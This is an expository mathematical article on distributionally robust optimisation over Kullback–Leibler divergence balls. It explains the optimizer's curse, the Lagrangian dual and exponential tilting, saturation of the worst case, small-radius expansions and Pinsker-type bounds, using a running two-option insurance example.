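# Distributionally robust optimisation with KL-divergence balls: how the radius affects suboptimality

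## Deciding with an estimated model, and the robust alternative

Distributionally robust optimisation is a method for making decisions whose outcomes depend on chance when the probabilities are not known exactly. The decision maker chooses a set of plausible probability distributions, finds the highest expected cost of each decision under any distribution in the set, and takes the decision for which that cost is lowest. One common version starts from a single estimated distribution and includes every distribution within a chosen radius of it, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory. A larger radius protects against larger errors in the estimate but gives up more performance if the estimate was good.

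### Choosing by the estimate

A decision x has cost c(x, ξ), where ξ is an uncertain outcome with distribution P. A decision maker who knew P would normally pick the x with the lowest expected cost, E_P[c(x, ξ)]. This problem is called a stochastic program, and Beale and Dantzig independently introduced it in 1955, according to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024). In practice P is unknown and the decision maker has n past observations. The simplest approach is to replace P with the empirical distribution P̂, which gives each observation probability 1/n, and pick the x with the lowest average cost over the data. Operations researchers call this sample average approximation, and in machine learning it is called empirical risk minimisation. One can also fit a parametric model, such as a normal distribution, and optimise against that. The distribution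 used in place of P is called the nominal model.

A decision maker has two options. Option A is like buying insurance and always costs 0.15. Option B is like going uninsured and costs 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. B is the better choice because its expected cost is 0.10.

Now suppose the decision maker does not know B's 0.1 probability of loss and has only ten past records of B. The records contain no loss with probability 0.349, exactly one with probability 0.387, and two or more with probability 0.264. With no loss or one, B's estimated cost is 0 or 0.1, and the decision maker chooses B. With two or more, it is at least 0.2, and the decision maker chooses A. Averaged over all possible data sets, the estimated cost of the chosen option is 0.078. Its true expected cost is 0.113, because about a quarter of the time the decision maker chooses A, which costs an extra 0.05. Even the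 best option costs 0.10, so the average estimate is lower than any decision can achieve. With fifty records the two averages are closer, at 0.097 and 0.106, but the estimated cost is still lower than the true one.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. They showed that a decision maker who picks the option with the best estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the example, B's estimated cost averages exactly 0.1 and A's is exact, but selection introduces a bias because B tends to be chosen when the data underestimate its cost. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with three options that are all truly worth zero, each estimated with an independent normal error of standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate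 on average.

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) sets out the general argument, which needs only Jensen's inequality. For any fixed x, the average cost over the data is an unbiased estimate of the true expected cost. But the decision maker chooses the x with the lowest estimated cost, and the expectation of a minimum is never larger than the minimum of the expectations. The estimated cost of the chosen x is therefore too low on average, while its true cost can never fall below the true optimum. This bias is closely related to what statisticians call overfitting, and Kuhn and colleagues list names for it from other fields, including "optimization bias" and error maximisation.

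More data reduce the amount by which a decision's true expected cost exceeds its predicted cost, but do not make such an excess much rarer. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, call the probability of this excess the out-of-sample disappointment. For a fixed decision, the sample average underestimates the true cost about half the time, however large n is. Optimising over decisions does not help, because the probability that the estimate falls below the true cost of the chosen decision does not vanish as the sample grows (*Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2023). A Bayesian treatment does not remove the problem either. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets*, point out that minimising expected cost under posterior beliefs inherits any error in those beliefs,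 and that an overly concentrated prior combined with few observations tends to make the decision too optimistic.

### The KL ball and the robust problem

The KL divergence of a distribution Q from a distribution P is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. For a finite list of outcomes i with probabilities qᵢ and pᵢ,

KL(Q‖P) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ),

with natural logarithms. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. Let P be the true model of option B, with loss probability 0.1, and let Q be a rival model with loss probability 0.2. Then

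KL(Q‖P) = 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.9) = 0.1386 − 0.0942 = 0.0444.

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.1 log(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.8) = 0.0367, so the order matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If P gives some outcome probability zero and Q does not, KL(Q‖P) is infinite.

The KL ball of radius ρ around a nominal model P contains every distribution Q with KL(Q‖P) at most ρ. Many authors call such a set an ambiguity set. Around the model of option B, a ball of radius 0.0444 contains every loss probability from about 0.024 to 0.2. If the nominal model gives a loss probability zero, as P̂ does after ten records without a loss, the ball contains no model in which a loss can happen, whatever the radius. Some researchers reverse the arguments and use the set of all Q with KL(P‖Q) at most ρ, which has different properties. Kuhn and colleagues call it the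 likelihood ambiguity set.

The robust cost of a decision is its highest expected cost over the ball, or with rewards in place of costs, its lowest expected reward. The robust problem is to find

min over x of max over Q with KL(Q‖P̂) ≤ ρ of E_Q[c(x, ξ)].

The inner maximisation is over whole distributions, but it reduces to a search over a single number, which is a large part of the KL ball's appeal. The example with options A and B can be solved without this reduction. If the nominal model is correct and ρ is 0.0444, the worst distribution in the ball gives B a loss probability of 0.2, so B's robust cost is 0.2. A costs 0.15 under every distribution, so the robust decision is A, although B is cheaper under the nominal model. At ρ = 0 the ball contains only the nominal model, so the robust problem is the same as the ordinary one.

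The worst-case idea is older than the KL version. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied a merchant who must order stock before learning the demand, and looked for the order that does best under the worst demand distribution with a given mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues observe that very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so such a set always contains implausible ones, even when there are plenty of data to rule them out. Economists came to the KL ball through robust control, the engineering theory of controllers that must work on an imperfectly known system. In Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, a decision maker surrounds one approximating model with a "cloud of other models", limits the cloud by relative entropy (another name for KL divergence), and imagines a malevolent opponent who picks the worst of them. Ben-Tal,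 den Hertog and colleagues (2013), in *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities*, showed that when the unknown quantities are the probabilities of a list of outcomes, sets based on KL and similar divergences arise naturally as confidence sets. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, allowed general distributions, including continuous and unbounded ones, and found that the robust problem is often no harder to solve than the original. They acknowledged that they had no data-based rule for the size of the ball when the distribution is continuous.

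### Two reasons to draw a ball

A decision maker may draw a ball around P̂ to allow for sampling error. In that case the data and the future outcomes both come from P, and P̂ differs from P only because n is finite. The KL divergence between the two typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the radius of a ball meant to cover the error can shrink at that rate too. According to Kuhn and colleagues, if the nominal model converges to the true distribution and the radius decays to zero, the robust problem eventually becomes the ordinary problem under the true distribution. Not all rules for setting the radius require the ball to contain P. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) contrasts two calibrations. One makes the ball cover P with a prescribed probability, and the other uses a smaller ball that may hardly ever contain P but still delivers the guarantee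 on cost.

The other reason is that the data may come from a different place than the one where the decision applies. Suppose the records of option B come from one city, and the decision maker is about to act in another, where the loss probability is 0.2. Ten thousand more records from the first city would give a very precise estimate of its own loss probability, 0.1, but no information about the second city's. A ball of radius 0.0444 around the first city's model is just large enough to include the second city's model, and the robust choice of A saves 0.05 there. This radius is a judgement about how different the two cities might be, so there is no reason for it to depend on n.

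In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) explain that the radius should shrink as ρ/n for good performance under the true distribution but stay fixed at ρ for robustness to a shift. They focus on shifts, including hidden subpopulations on which a model with good average performance does badly, such as speakers with minority accents in speech recognition. In their experiments, the robust model had somewhat worse average performance but lower losses on the difficult groups.

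Some papers use one ball to protect against both estimation error and distribution shift. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) does this with a Wasserstein ball, which measures closeness by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The protection holds whenever the distribution at the time of use lies inside the ball. This design is reasonable, but more data can reduce only the part of the radius that covers estimation error, so a rule that shrinks the whole radius as n grows would remove the protection against shift.

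### Three measures of suboptimality

How much a robust decision loses depends on which decision one means and on whether one compares expected costs or robust costs.

The cost of robustness is the extra expected cost of the robust decision when the nominal model is exactly right. It does not depend on data. It equals the expected cost under the true P of the decision that solves the robust problem around P, minus the lowest expected cost that any decision achieves under P.

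Solving the robust problem around P̂ gives a decision computed from data. Its out-of-sample excess cost is its expected cost under the true P minus the same lowest expected cost.

The robust excess cost also evaluates the decision computed from data, but it compares robust costs. It is the decision's robust cost over the ball around the true P, minus the robust cost of the best robust decision for that ball.

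For the two options, with ten records and an average over all the data sets that could arise, the three come out as follows.

| Measure | Radius 0.0444 | Radius going to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of robustness | 0.050 | 0 |
| Out-of-sample excess cost | 0.033 | 0.013 |
| Robust excess cost | 0.017 | 0.013 |

At radius 0.0444, the robust decision under the true model is A, whose expected cost is 0.05 higher than B's. A decision maker with ten records picks A whenever the records show at least one loss, which happens 65% of the time, so the average excess expected cost is 65% of 0.05, or 0.033. In the other 35% of cases the records show no loss, the ball around P̂ has no effect, and the decision maker picks B. B's robust cost is 0.2 against A's 0.15, so the average excess robust cost is 35% of 0.05, or 0.017. As the radius goes to zero, the robust decision under the true model returns to B and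 its excess expected cost falls to zero. The two averages both settle at 0.013, the error from learning from ten samples, because robust cost and expected cost become equal.

Whether robustness helps out of sample depends on the true loss probability. It looks unfavourable in the table, but had the loss probability been 0.2, the same radius would have cut the out-of-sample excess cost from 0.019 to 0.005. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample*, explain that robust solutions sometimes do better out of sample than the sample average decision, but are not guaranteed to. They show that a decision maker who considers best-case models as well as worst-case ones can always beat the sample average, but the optimistic solutions are more sensitive to errors in the model.

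Much of the confusion about "the bound" comes from reading a bound on one measure as a bound on another. Duchi and Namkoong, for example, bound the robust excess cost for divergences that penalise large reweightings more steeply than KL does, and with ρ fixed their bound goes to zero as n grows. The excess cost under the true distribution can remain positive even with unlimited data. With unlimited records and a radius of 0.0444, the decision maker knows that B's loss probability is 0.1 but still chooses A, so the expected cost is 0.05 higher than necessary while the robust excess cost is exactly zero. The opposite mistake is just as easy at small radii, where a formula for the cost of robustness correctly goes to zero but the error from having only ten records remains.

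## Solving the worst case over a KL ball

For a fixed decision x, write c for its cost c(x, ξ). Finding its robust cost directly means searching over every distribution in the ball, and if ξ is continuous that search has infinitely many dimensions. Hu and Hong proved the formula that reduces it to a search over one number, λ:

robust cost = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λ log E_P[exp(c/λ)] + λρ }.

The expectation on the right uses only the nominal model P, which the decision maker has. At λ = 0 the expression is defined as its limit, the highest cost possible under P.

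### Charging the adversary for each unit of divergence

It helps to imagine an adversary who picks Q to make the expected cost as high as possible. Suppose first that there is no ball. The adversary may pick any Q but pays λ for each unit of KL divergence from P. The Gibbs formula, also called the Donsker–Varadhan formula, gives the best the adversary can do:

max over Q of { E_Q[c] − λ KL(Q‖P) } = λ log E_P[exp(c/λ)].

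Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, gives a short proof for rewards, which works for costs after a change of sign. Define the tilted distribution Q_λ by multiplying each probability under P by exp(c/λ) and rescaling so that the total is one:

Q_λ(ξ) = P(ξ) exp(c/λ) / E_P[exp(c/λ)].

Taking logarithms gives log(Q_λ/P) = c/λ − log E_P[exp(c/λ)]. For any Q, log(Q/P) is the sum of log(Q/Q_λ) and log(Q_λ/P). Averaging that sum under Q gives

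KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q_λ) + E_Q[c]/λ − log E_P[exp(c/λ)],

and multiplying by λ and rearranging gives

E_Q[c] − λ KL(Q‖P) = λ log E_P[exp(c/λ)] − λ KL(Q‖Q_λ).

The first term on the right does not depend on Q. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when Q equals Q_λ. So the tilted distribution Q_λ is the adversary's unique best choice, and the first term is the value it achieves.

The multiplier λ has the same units as the loss. If one outcome's loss exceeds another's by λ, tilting multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by e. A large λ therefore leaves P almost unchanged, and a small λ moves nearly all the probability onto the outcomes with the largest losses.

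For an unbounded cost, the formula requires E_P[exp(c/λ)] to be finite. For Q_λ to reach the maximum, *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) adds the condition that the cost has a finite average under Q_λ.

### Putting the ball back

Now restrict the adversary to the ball. For any Q inside it, ρ − KL(Q‖P) is zero or positive, so adding λ times this slack to the expected cost cannot lower it. With the Gibbs formula this gives

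E_Q[c] ≤ E_Q[c] − λ KL(Q‖P) + λρ ≤ λ log E_P[exp(c/λ)] + λρ.

The right-hand side is a function g(λ), where λ is the Lagrange multiplier on the KL constraint. Weak duality is the result that g(λ) is an upper bound on the robust cost for every positive λ. Strong duality is the claim that the lowest of these bounds equals the robust cost.

The slope of g settles the matter when the cost is bounded. Differentiating, and using the expression for log(Q_λ/P) above, gives

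g′(λ) = ρ − KL(Q_λ‖P).

If g has its minimum at some positive λ*, its slope there is zero, so the tilted distribution Q_λ* has a divergence of exactly ρ and lies on the boundary of the ball. Its expected cost is λ* log E_P[exp(c/λ*)] + λ*ρ, which equals the upper bound g(λ*). Q_λ* is therefore the worst distribution in the ball.

For option B in the running example, at radius 0.0444, the formula gives an upper bound on the robust cost of 0.215 at λ = 2 and 0.203 at λ = 1. The bound is smallest at λ* = 1.233, where exp(1/λ*) is 2.25. Tilting therefore changes the odds of a loss from 1:9 to 2.25:9, which is a loss probability of 0.2. The formula's two terms at λ* are 0.145 and 0.055, which sum to 0.2, the robust cost calculated directly in the previous section.

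A more general proof of strong duality does not need a minimum at a positive λ. Hu and Hong rewrite the problem in terms of the ratio L = Q/P. The expected cost becomes E_P[cL], which is linear in L, and the constraint becomes E_P[L log L] ≤ ρ, which is convex. Such a problem has no duality gap if some point satisfies the constraint strictly, and P does so whenever ρ is positive because its divergence from itself is zero. Kuhn and colleagues prove strong duality for every positive radius, assuming only that the expected cost under P is not minus infinity. At ρ = 0 the formula still holds as a limit. As λ grows, g falls towards E_P[c], but no finite λ reaches it unless the cost is constant. λ* is therefore large when the ball is small.

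When the objective is a reward r to maximise, the robust value is the lowest expected reward over the ball, and the same argument gives

max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E_P[exp(−r/λ)] − λρ }.

The adversary now tilts towards low rewards, in proportion to exp(−r/λ).

The worst case has a closed form when the cost is normal under P with mean m and standard deviation s. Then λ log E_P[exp(c/λ)] equals m + s²/(2λ). Adding λρ and minimising over λ gives λ* = s/√(2ρ) and a robust cost of m + s√(2ρ). The worst distribution is also normal, with the same standard deviation and a higher mean. For example, a cost with mean 100 and standard deviation 20 has a robust cost of about 106 at radius 0.0444.

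### When the ball reaches the highest cost

The slope argument assumed a minimum at a positive λ. If the ball is large enough, no such minimum exists, because the adversary can reach the highest cost with a KL divergence smaller than the radius.

Let M be the highest cost that P allows and let κ be its probability, P(c = M). To make the expected cost equal to M, the adversary must put all the probability on outcomes that cost M. The least divergent way to do this is to condition P on the event c = M, which divides the probability of each of those outcomes by κ and sets the others to zero. The ratio to P is then 1/κ everywhere on the event, so the divergence is log(1/κ). Any other distribution Q on the same outcomes has a divergence of log(1/κ) plus KL(Q‖P(· | c = M)), which is larger. So the ball contains a distribution with expected cost M exactly when

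ρ ≥ log(1/κ).

No distribution that P allows has a higher expected cost than M, so beyond this threshold a larger ball changes nothing.

The dual formula gives the same result. As λ falls to zero, Q_λ approaches P conditioned on c = M, and the slope of g approaches ρ − log(1/κ). If this limit is zero or positive, g rises from the start because KL(Q_λ‖P) shrinks as λ grows, so the minimum of g is M, at λ = 0. If the limit is negative, g first falls and later rises, so λ* is positive. Hu and Hong prove both directions.

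For option B, κ is 0.1 and the threshold is log 10, about 2.30. The worst-case probability of a loss is 0.69 at radius 1, 0.95 at radius 2, and 1 from radius 2.30 onwards. If the cost has a continuous distribution up to its maximum, κ is zero, and the robust cost approaches M as the radius grows but never reaches it.

The threshold depends on the decision. Kocuk (2020), in *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications*, computes a related limit, log(1/p_min), that is the same for every decision. Here p_min is the smallest positive probability under P, and a ball of that radius contains every distribution on the outcomes with positive probability under P. Suppose the rarest outcome has probability 0.01 and a low cost, and the outcome with the highest cost has probability 0.3. The ball contains all of these distributions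 only when its radius reaches 4.61, but the robust cost of this decision stops growing at a radius of 1.20.

Saturation can also make the robust problem useless for ranking decisions. Hu and Hong study decisions that either succeed, at cost 0, or fail, at cost 1. A decision's worst-case failure probability rises with its nominal one, so at any radius below saturation the most reliable decision under P is also the robust choice. Once the ball is large enough for the adversary to make even that decision fail for certain, all decisions have the same robust cost of 1.

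The conditioning argument also helps interpret the radius. A ball of radius log(1/β) lets the adversary condition P on any event with probability at least β. *Distributionally Robust LQG with Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity Sets* (Fochesato, Falconi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on controlling noisy linear systems, uses this to relate the ball to conditional value at risk, the average cost in the worst fraction β of cases. The robust cost at radius log(1/β) is at least the conditional value at risk. For β = 0.05 the radius is about 3.0, which is past saturation for option B.

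### What no radius can include

An outcome that is impossible under P is also impossible under every distribution in the ball. Tilting leaves its probability at zero, since it multiplies that probability by exp(c/λ). The "highest cost" in the threshold is therefore the highest cost possible under P. This may be far below the highest cost that can occur in practice, especially when P is the empirical distribution of a few records.

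If the nominal distribution P has a density, every Q in the ball has one too, so a ball around a normal model of demand contains no distribution in which demand is exactly 100 with probability one half. Hu and Hong point out that the worst distribution is spread over the same outcomes as P, whereas in many other robust problems it puts all its probability on a few points.

If the cost has such a heavy tail under P that E_P[exp(c/λ)] is infinite for every λ, the formula gives an infinite robust cost for every positive radius. Hu and Hong show that the true worst-case cost is also infinite, because the ball contains distributions with arbitrarily high expected cost.

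The worst-case expected cost over a KL ball can be infinite even when the mean under P is finite. For example, a cost that exceeds any R ≥ 1 with probability 1/R² under P has a mean of 2. The adversary can mix P with a small amount, ε, of P conditioned on the cost exceeding R. KL divergence is convex, so the mixture's divergence is at most ε log(R²), and ε = ρ/(2 log R) keeps it within a ball of radius ρ. The expected cost is then at least εR = ρR/(2 log R), which grows without limit as R does. At a radius of 0.01, the expected cost is above 360 for R = 1,000,000 and above 240,000 for R = 1,000,000,000, although the adversary shifts less than 0.04% of the probability in either case.

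This failure is easy to miss because a finite sample always has a largest cost, so the formula applied to the sample returns a finite number even when the robust cost under the distribution that produced the sample is infinite. Hu and Hong suggest limiting how far the ratio Q/P may stray, but leave that for later work.

Costs with lighter tails cause no such difficulty, though they may restrict λ. If the cost is exponentially distributed with mean 1, E_P[exp(c/λ)] is finite only for λ above 1, so the search is limited to those values. In unusual cases the minimum is at the edge of the allowed range. The formula still gives the robust cost, but no distribution in the ball attains it.

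### Fixing the penalty instead of the radius

A decision maker can also stop at the penalised problem, choosing λ directly and picking the decision with the lowest value of

λ log E_P[exp(c/λ)].

Hansen and Sargent brought this form into economics, where it is known as multiplier preferences. According to Hashidate, Tomasz Strzalecki later derived it from axioms about choice. In finance the same expression is the entropic risk measure. It approaches the expected cost as λ grows and the highest possible cost as λ falls to zero. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) shows that in control problems, a planner who fears errors in the model and uses a KL penalty acts exactly like a risk-sensitive planner who trusts the model, so we cannot tell from the formula alone which motive a decision maker has.

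For a single decision, each form can be computed from the other. The robust cost at radius ρ is the minimum over λ of the penalised cost plus λρ, and the penalised cost at λ is the maximum over ρ of the robust cost minus λρ. *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026) proves the corresponding conversions for a trading problem.

The penalised and radius-constrained forms can favour different decisions, because each decision has its own λ*. At radius 0.0444, option B has λ* = 1.233 and a penalised cost of 0.145 at that λ. Option A's cost is certain, so its penalised cost is 0.15 at any λ. Fixing λ at 1.233 therefore selects B, while fixing the radius at 0.0444 selects A. The choices differ because the robust cost includes the term λ*ρ, which adds 0.055 for B and nothing for A, since a constant cost has λ* = 0. Solving the penalised problem recovers the robust decision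 if λ is set to that decision's λ*, but we don't know this value until we solve the robust problem.

Fochesato and colleagues raise a related objection to earlier work in control that fixed the penalty, which is that the worst distribution is not guaranteed to lie in the ball the designer had in mind. In the running example, a designer who sets λ = 0.5 guards against a loss probability of 0.45. The divergence there is 0.41, about nine times the radius of 0.0444.

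Converting all costs from pounds to pence does not change the robust decision at a given radius ρ, but it can change the decision at a given λ unless λ is also multiplied by 100. A radius is therefore easier to transfer between problems.

The penalised form is simpler to solve because it needs no search over λ, and it suits problems with many stages. *InFlow* (2026), a paper on operating seasonal energy storage, applies the Gibbs formula inside dynamic programming to choose controls and to guard against errors in the model of how the system evolves. *Continuous-time Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Quadratic Variation Penalty* (2024) notes that one can fix the coefficient in advance as part of the agent's preferences, or treat it as the multiplier of a ball and let the radius determine it. The radius is the better starting point when the decision maker can say which rival models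 to protect against, as with the second city in the previous section.

### Computing the robust decision

Replacing the inner maximisation with its dual turns the whole robust problem into a single minimisation:

min over x and λ ≥ 0 of { λ log E_P[exp(c(x, ξ)/λ)] + λρ }.

Hu and Hong show that if the cost is convex in x, the objective is jointly convex in x and λ. This is because, for each fixed ratio L, E_P[cL] − λ(E_P[L log L] − ρ) is convex in (x, λ), and the maximum of a family of convex functions is convex. A problem with d decision variables therefore becomes a convex problem with d + 1 variables. If P is an empirical distribution, the expectation is a finite sum that can be computed exactly. If P is continuous and the expectation has no closed form, it can be approximated by an average over N random draws from P, and Hu and Hong show that the resulting solutions converge to those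 of the original problem as N grows.

For a fixed decision, a simple alternative is to solve KL(Q_λ‖P) = ρ for λ by bisection, since the left side decreases as λ rises. With either method, the exponentials can overflow when λ is small. For costs around 1 and λ = 0.001, exp(c/λ) is far too large for ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Subtracting the highest cost M inside the exponential and adding it back outside the logarithm avoids the overflow without changing the value.

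Kocuk instead describes the KL ball with exponential cones, which suits problems with integer decisions. The exponential cone is the set of triples (a, b, d) with b > 0 and a ≥ b exp(d/b), together with its boundary points. The condition t ≥ p log(p/q) holds exactly when (q, p, −t) lies in this cone, so one cone constraint per outcome, plus a limit on the sum of the t's, describes the ball. Taking the dual gives a minimisation that commercial solvers accept directly. It has one more variable than the formula above, and minimising over that variable by hand gives back λ log E_P[exp(c/λ)] + λρ. If the original decision problem is linear with integer variables, the robust version is an integer program with cone constraints.

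Kocuk tested this on the newsvendor problem, the stock-ordering decision that Scarf studied. Each unit ordered cost 1, each unit of unmet demand cost 2, and each unsold unit cost 1. The seller estimated demand from 100 draws of a uniform, binomial or Poisson distribution. Kocuk compared radii from zero to a quarter of log(1/p_min) on another 100 draws. The robust orders had slightly higher average costs, but the spread of costs and the average of the worst cases fell markedly. Because the test draws came from the same distribution as the training draws, the experiment measures the tradeoff between average cost and risk, not protection against a change in the demand distribution.

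The dual can be solved quickly enough to repeat at every step of a larger computation. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) does this while fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning. At each update, the method divides the model's responses into short spans of text, computes a loss for each span, and finds the best λ for a ball of radius 0.01 around the nominal weighting of the spans. It then trains on the tilted weights, which emphasise the spans with the highest loss. On the paper's mathematics task, training took 11 hours 41 minutes, compared with 10 hours for the same method without the ball. The KL version scored higher than that baseline on two of three coding benchmarks and 2.4 percentage points lower on the third.

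## How the worst-case cost grows with the radius

The dual formula gives the robust cost at one radius at a time. For small radii, there is also an explicit formula in ρ that uses only the mean, variance and skewness of the cost under the nominal model. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) derived it for general distributions, and several later papers extended it to data.

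### The expansion for small balls

Let m be the mean of the cost under P, s its standard deviation, and κ₃ its third central moment, E_P[(c − m)³], which is positive when the cost has a long upper tail. It helps to work with β = 1/λ, which is small when λ is large. Around β = 0 the logarithm in the dual formula has the Taylor series

log E_P[exp(βc)] = mβ + s²β²/2 + κ₃β³/6 + terms of order β⁴.

Dividing by β and adding ρ/β turns the dual objective into

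m + s²β/2 + ρ/β + κ₃β²/6 + smaller terms.

The second term rises with β and the third falls. Their sum is smallest at β = √(2ρ)/s, where each equals s√(ρ/2), so together they contribute s√(2ρ). At the same β the skewness term equals κ₃ρ/(3s²). The exact minimiser differs slightly from √(2ρ)/s, but the objective is flat near its minimum, so the difference matters only at order ρ^(3/2). The result is

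robust cost = m + s√(2ρ) + κ₃ρ/(3s²) + terms of order ρ^(3/2).

Lam reached the same series by another route. He solved KL(Q_λ‖P) = ρ for 1/λ as a power series in √ρ and put the answer into the expected cost under the tilted distribution. His series also gives the optimal λ:

λ* = s/√(2ρ) + κ₃/(3s²) + smaller terms.

So as the radius goes to zero, λ* goes to infinity and the robust cost goes to the mean. Option B in the running example costs 1 with probability 0.1, so its mean cost is 0.1. At a radius of 10⁻⁶, its λ* is about 212 and its robust cost is 0.1004.

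These two facts are consistent because λ* is the slope of the robust cost as a function of the radius. In the dual objective, ρ appears only in the term λρ, so a small increase in ρ raises the minimum at rate λ*. Differentiating the expansion of the robust cost confirms this, giving exactly the two terms of λ* above. A curve that behaves like √ρ has an infinite slope at zero but a finite value there. The term λ*ρ shrinks to zero like s√(ρ/2).

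For the lowest expected cost over the ball, which is the robust value when c is a reward, the √ρ term changes sign but the skewness term does not. At a radius of 0.01, the loss probabilities in B's ball run from about 0.060 to 0.145, so they extend slightly further above the nominal probability than below it.

### Why the square root

Suppose the adversary changes each probability under P by a small relative amount h, so that Q = P(1 + h). The probabilities must still sum to one, so h averages zero under P. Expanding the logarithm in the definition of KL divergence gives

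KL(Q‖P) ≈ E_P[h²]/2.

The term linear in h vanishes from the divergence because h averages zero, but the expected cost changes by E_P[(c − m)h], which is linear in h. Doubling a small reweighting therefore doubles the extra cost and roughly quadruples the divergence. A radius of ρ limits the root-mean-square size of h to about √(2ρ), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the extra cost is at most about s√(2ρ). The best choice is h = √(2ρ)(c − m)/s, which raises or lowers the probability of each outcome in proportion to how far its cost lies above or below the mean. Exponential tilting takes approximately this form when λ is large.

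For two outcomes, *Information Gap and Feasibility-Aware Inference in Binomial Logistic Mixtures* (2026) proves that the divergence between two loss probabilities close to q is their squared difference divided by 2q(1 − q), plus a cubic remainder. Raising B's loss probability from 0.10 to 0.11 uses 0.00054 of divergence, and raising it from 0.10 to 0.12 uses 0.0021, about four times as much.

Making the radius ten times smaller therefore still leaves about a third of the extra cost. The square root arises because KL divergence is smooth at its centre. Blanchet and Shapiro (2023) show in *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* that a ball based on total variation, whose defining function has a kink there, gives an extra cost proportional to the radius itself.

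Lam concluded that the square root of KL divergence is the right scale for the effect of a modelling error. He also proved that when the alternatives are restricted to a one-parameter family containing P, the expected cost near P changes with √KL at a rate of at most s√2, the coefficient of √ρ.

### Costs that depend on many draws

Lam was mainly interested in simulated systems such as queues, where the cost depends on many independent draws from one uncertain distribution. Because every draw must follow the same Q, the worst-case problem is no longer convex, and the dual formula of the previous section does not solve it. The expansion still holds if s is replaced by the standard deviation of a sum, which a simulation can estimate. For each possible value x, the sum adds up, over all the draws, the expected cost given that the draw equals x. The term in ρ also gains a part that reflects how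 pairs of draws interact.

In Lam's example, customers arrive at a rate of 0.7 per server, service times are exponential with mean 1, and the aim is to estimate the probability that the hundredth customer waits longer than 1. With one server this probability is 0.519, and the estimated worst case is 0.519 + 1.685√ρ. A radius of ρ = 0.005 corresponds to an error of about 10% in the service rate and raises the worst case to about 0.64. With five servers the nominal probability is 0.084 and the coefficient of √ρ is 0.957, so the same radius gives a worst case of about 0.15, which is a larger relative increase.

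Lam also simulated the one-server queue with other service-time distributions, including gamma distributions and mixtures of exponentials. All the results appeared to stay within the first-order range for radii up to 0.005. Distributions that kept the mean service time at 1 changed the result much less than those that did not.

### A bound for every radius

The expansion describes what happens as ρ goes to zero and gives no guarantee at any particular radius. If the cost always lies between 0 and M, a simple bound holds at every radius:

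m ≤ robust cost ≤ m + M√(ρ/2).

The lower bound holds because P itself is in the ball. For the upper bound, consider log E_P[exp(βc)] as a function of β. Its second derivative is the variance of the cost under the tilted distribution with λ = 1/β. A quantity between 0 and M is never further than M/2 from the midpoint, so its variance is at most M²/4 under any distribution. At β = 0 the function is zero and its slope is m, and integrating twice gives

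log E_P[exp(βc)] ≤ mβ + M²β²/8,

which statisticians know as Hoeffding's lemma. Substituting this into the dual formula shows that the robust cost is at most m + M²β/8 + ρ/β for every positive β. At β = √(8ρ)/M the last two terms add up to M√(ρ/2), which completes the proof.

If the cost is 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise, the bound implies that the event's probability under Q exceeds its probability under P by at most √(KL(Q‖P)/2). This is Pinsker's inequality, which is why the bound on the robust cost is usually named after Pinsker.

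Gourgoulias, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2017) generalise the argument in *How biased is your model?* They show that substituting any upper bound on the cost's exponential moment into the dual formula gives an upper bound on the worst-case cost at every radius. They use such bounds because estimating an exponential moment accurately can take a lot of data, while a range or a variance is much easier to obtain.

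Pinsker's bound has the right dependence on ρ, but its constant is often too large. It bounds the extra cost by M√(ρ/2), while the leading term in the expansion is s√(2ρ). These are equal only if s = M/2, which requires the cost to be 0 or M with equal probability. For option B, s is 0.3 and M/2 is 0.5, so at small radii the bound overstates the extra cost by about two thirds.

A bound that uses the variance does better when s is small compared with M:

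robust cost ≤ m + s√(2ρ) + (2/3)Mρ.

*SPiDR* (2025), a paper on keeping controllers safe when they move from simulation to the real world, states this bound for costs in [0, M] and credits it to an earlier reinforcement learning paper, *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs* (2018). The bound's leading term is the same as the expansion's. Its second term is at least twice the expansion's, because κ₃ is at most Ms² and so κ₃ρ/(3s²) is at most Mρ/3.

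### The running example from small radii to large

Option B's worst-case loss probability is the largest q that satisfies

q log(q/0.1) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/0.9) ≤ ρ.

*The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) uses this two-outcome equation for the worst-case probability of an event. Since B's cost is 1 when the loss occurs, q is also B's robust cost. B has m = 0.1, s = 0.3 and κ₃ = 0.072, so its expansion is 0.1 + 0.3√(2ρ) + 0.267ρ.

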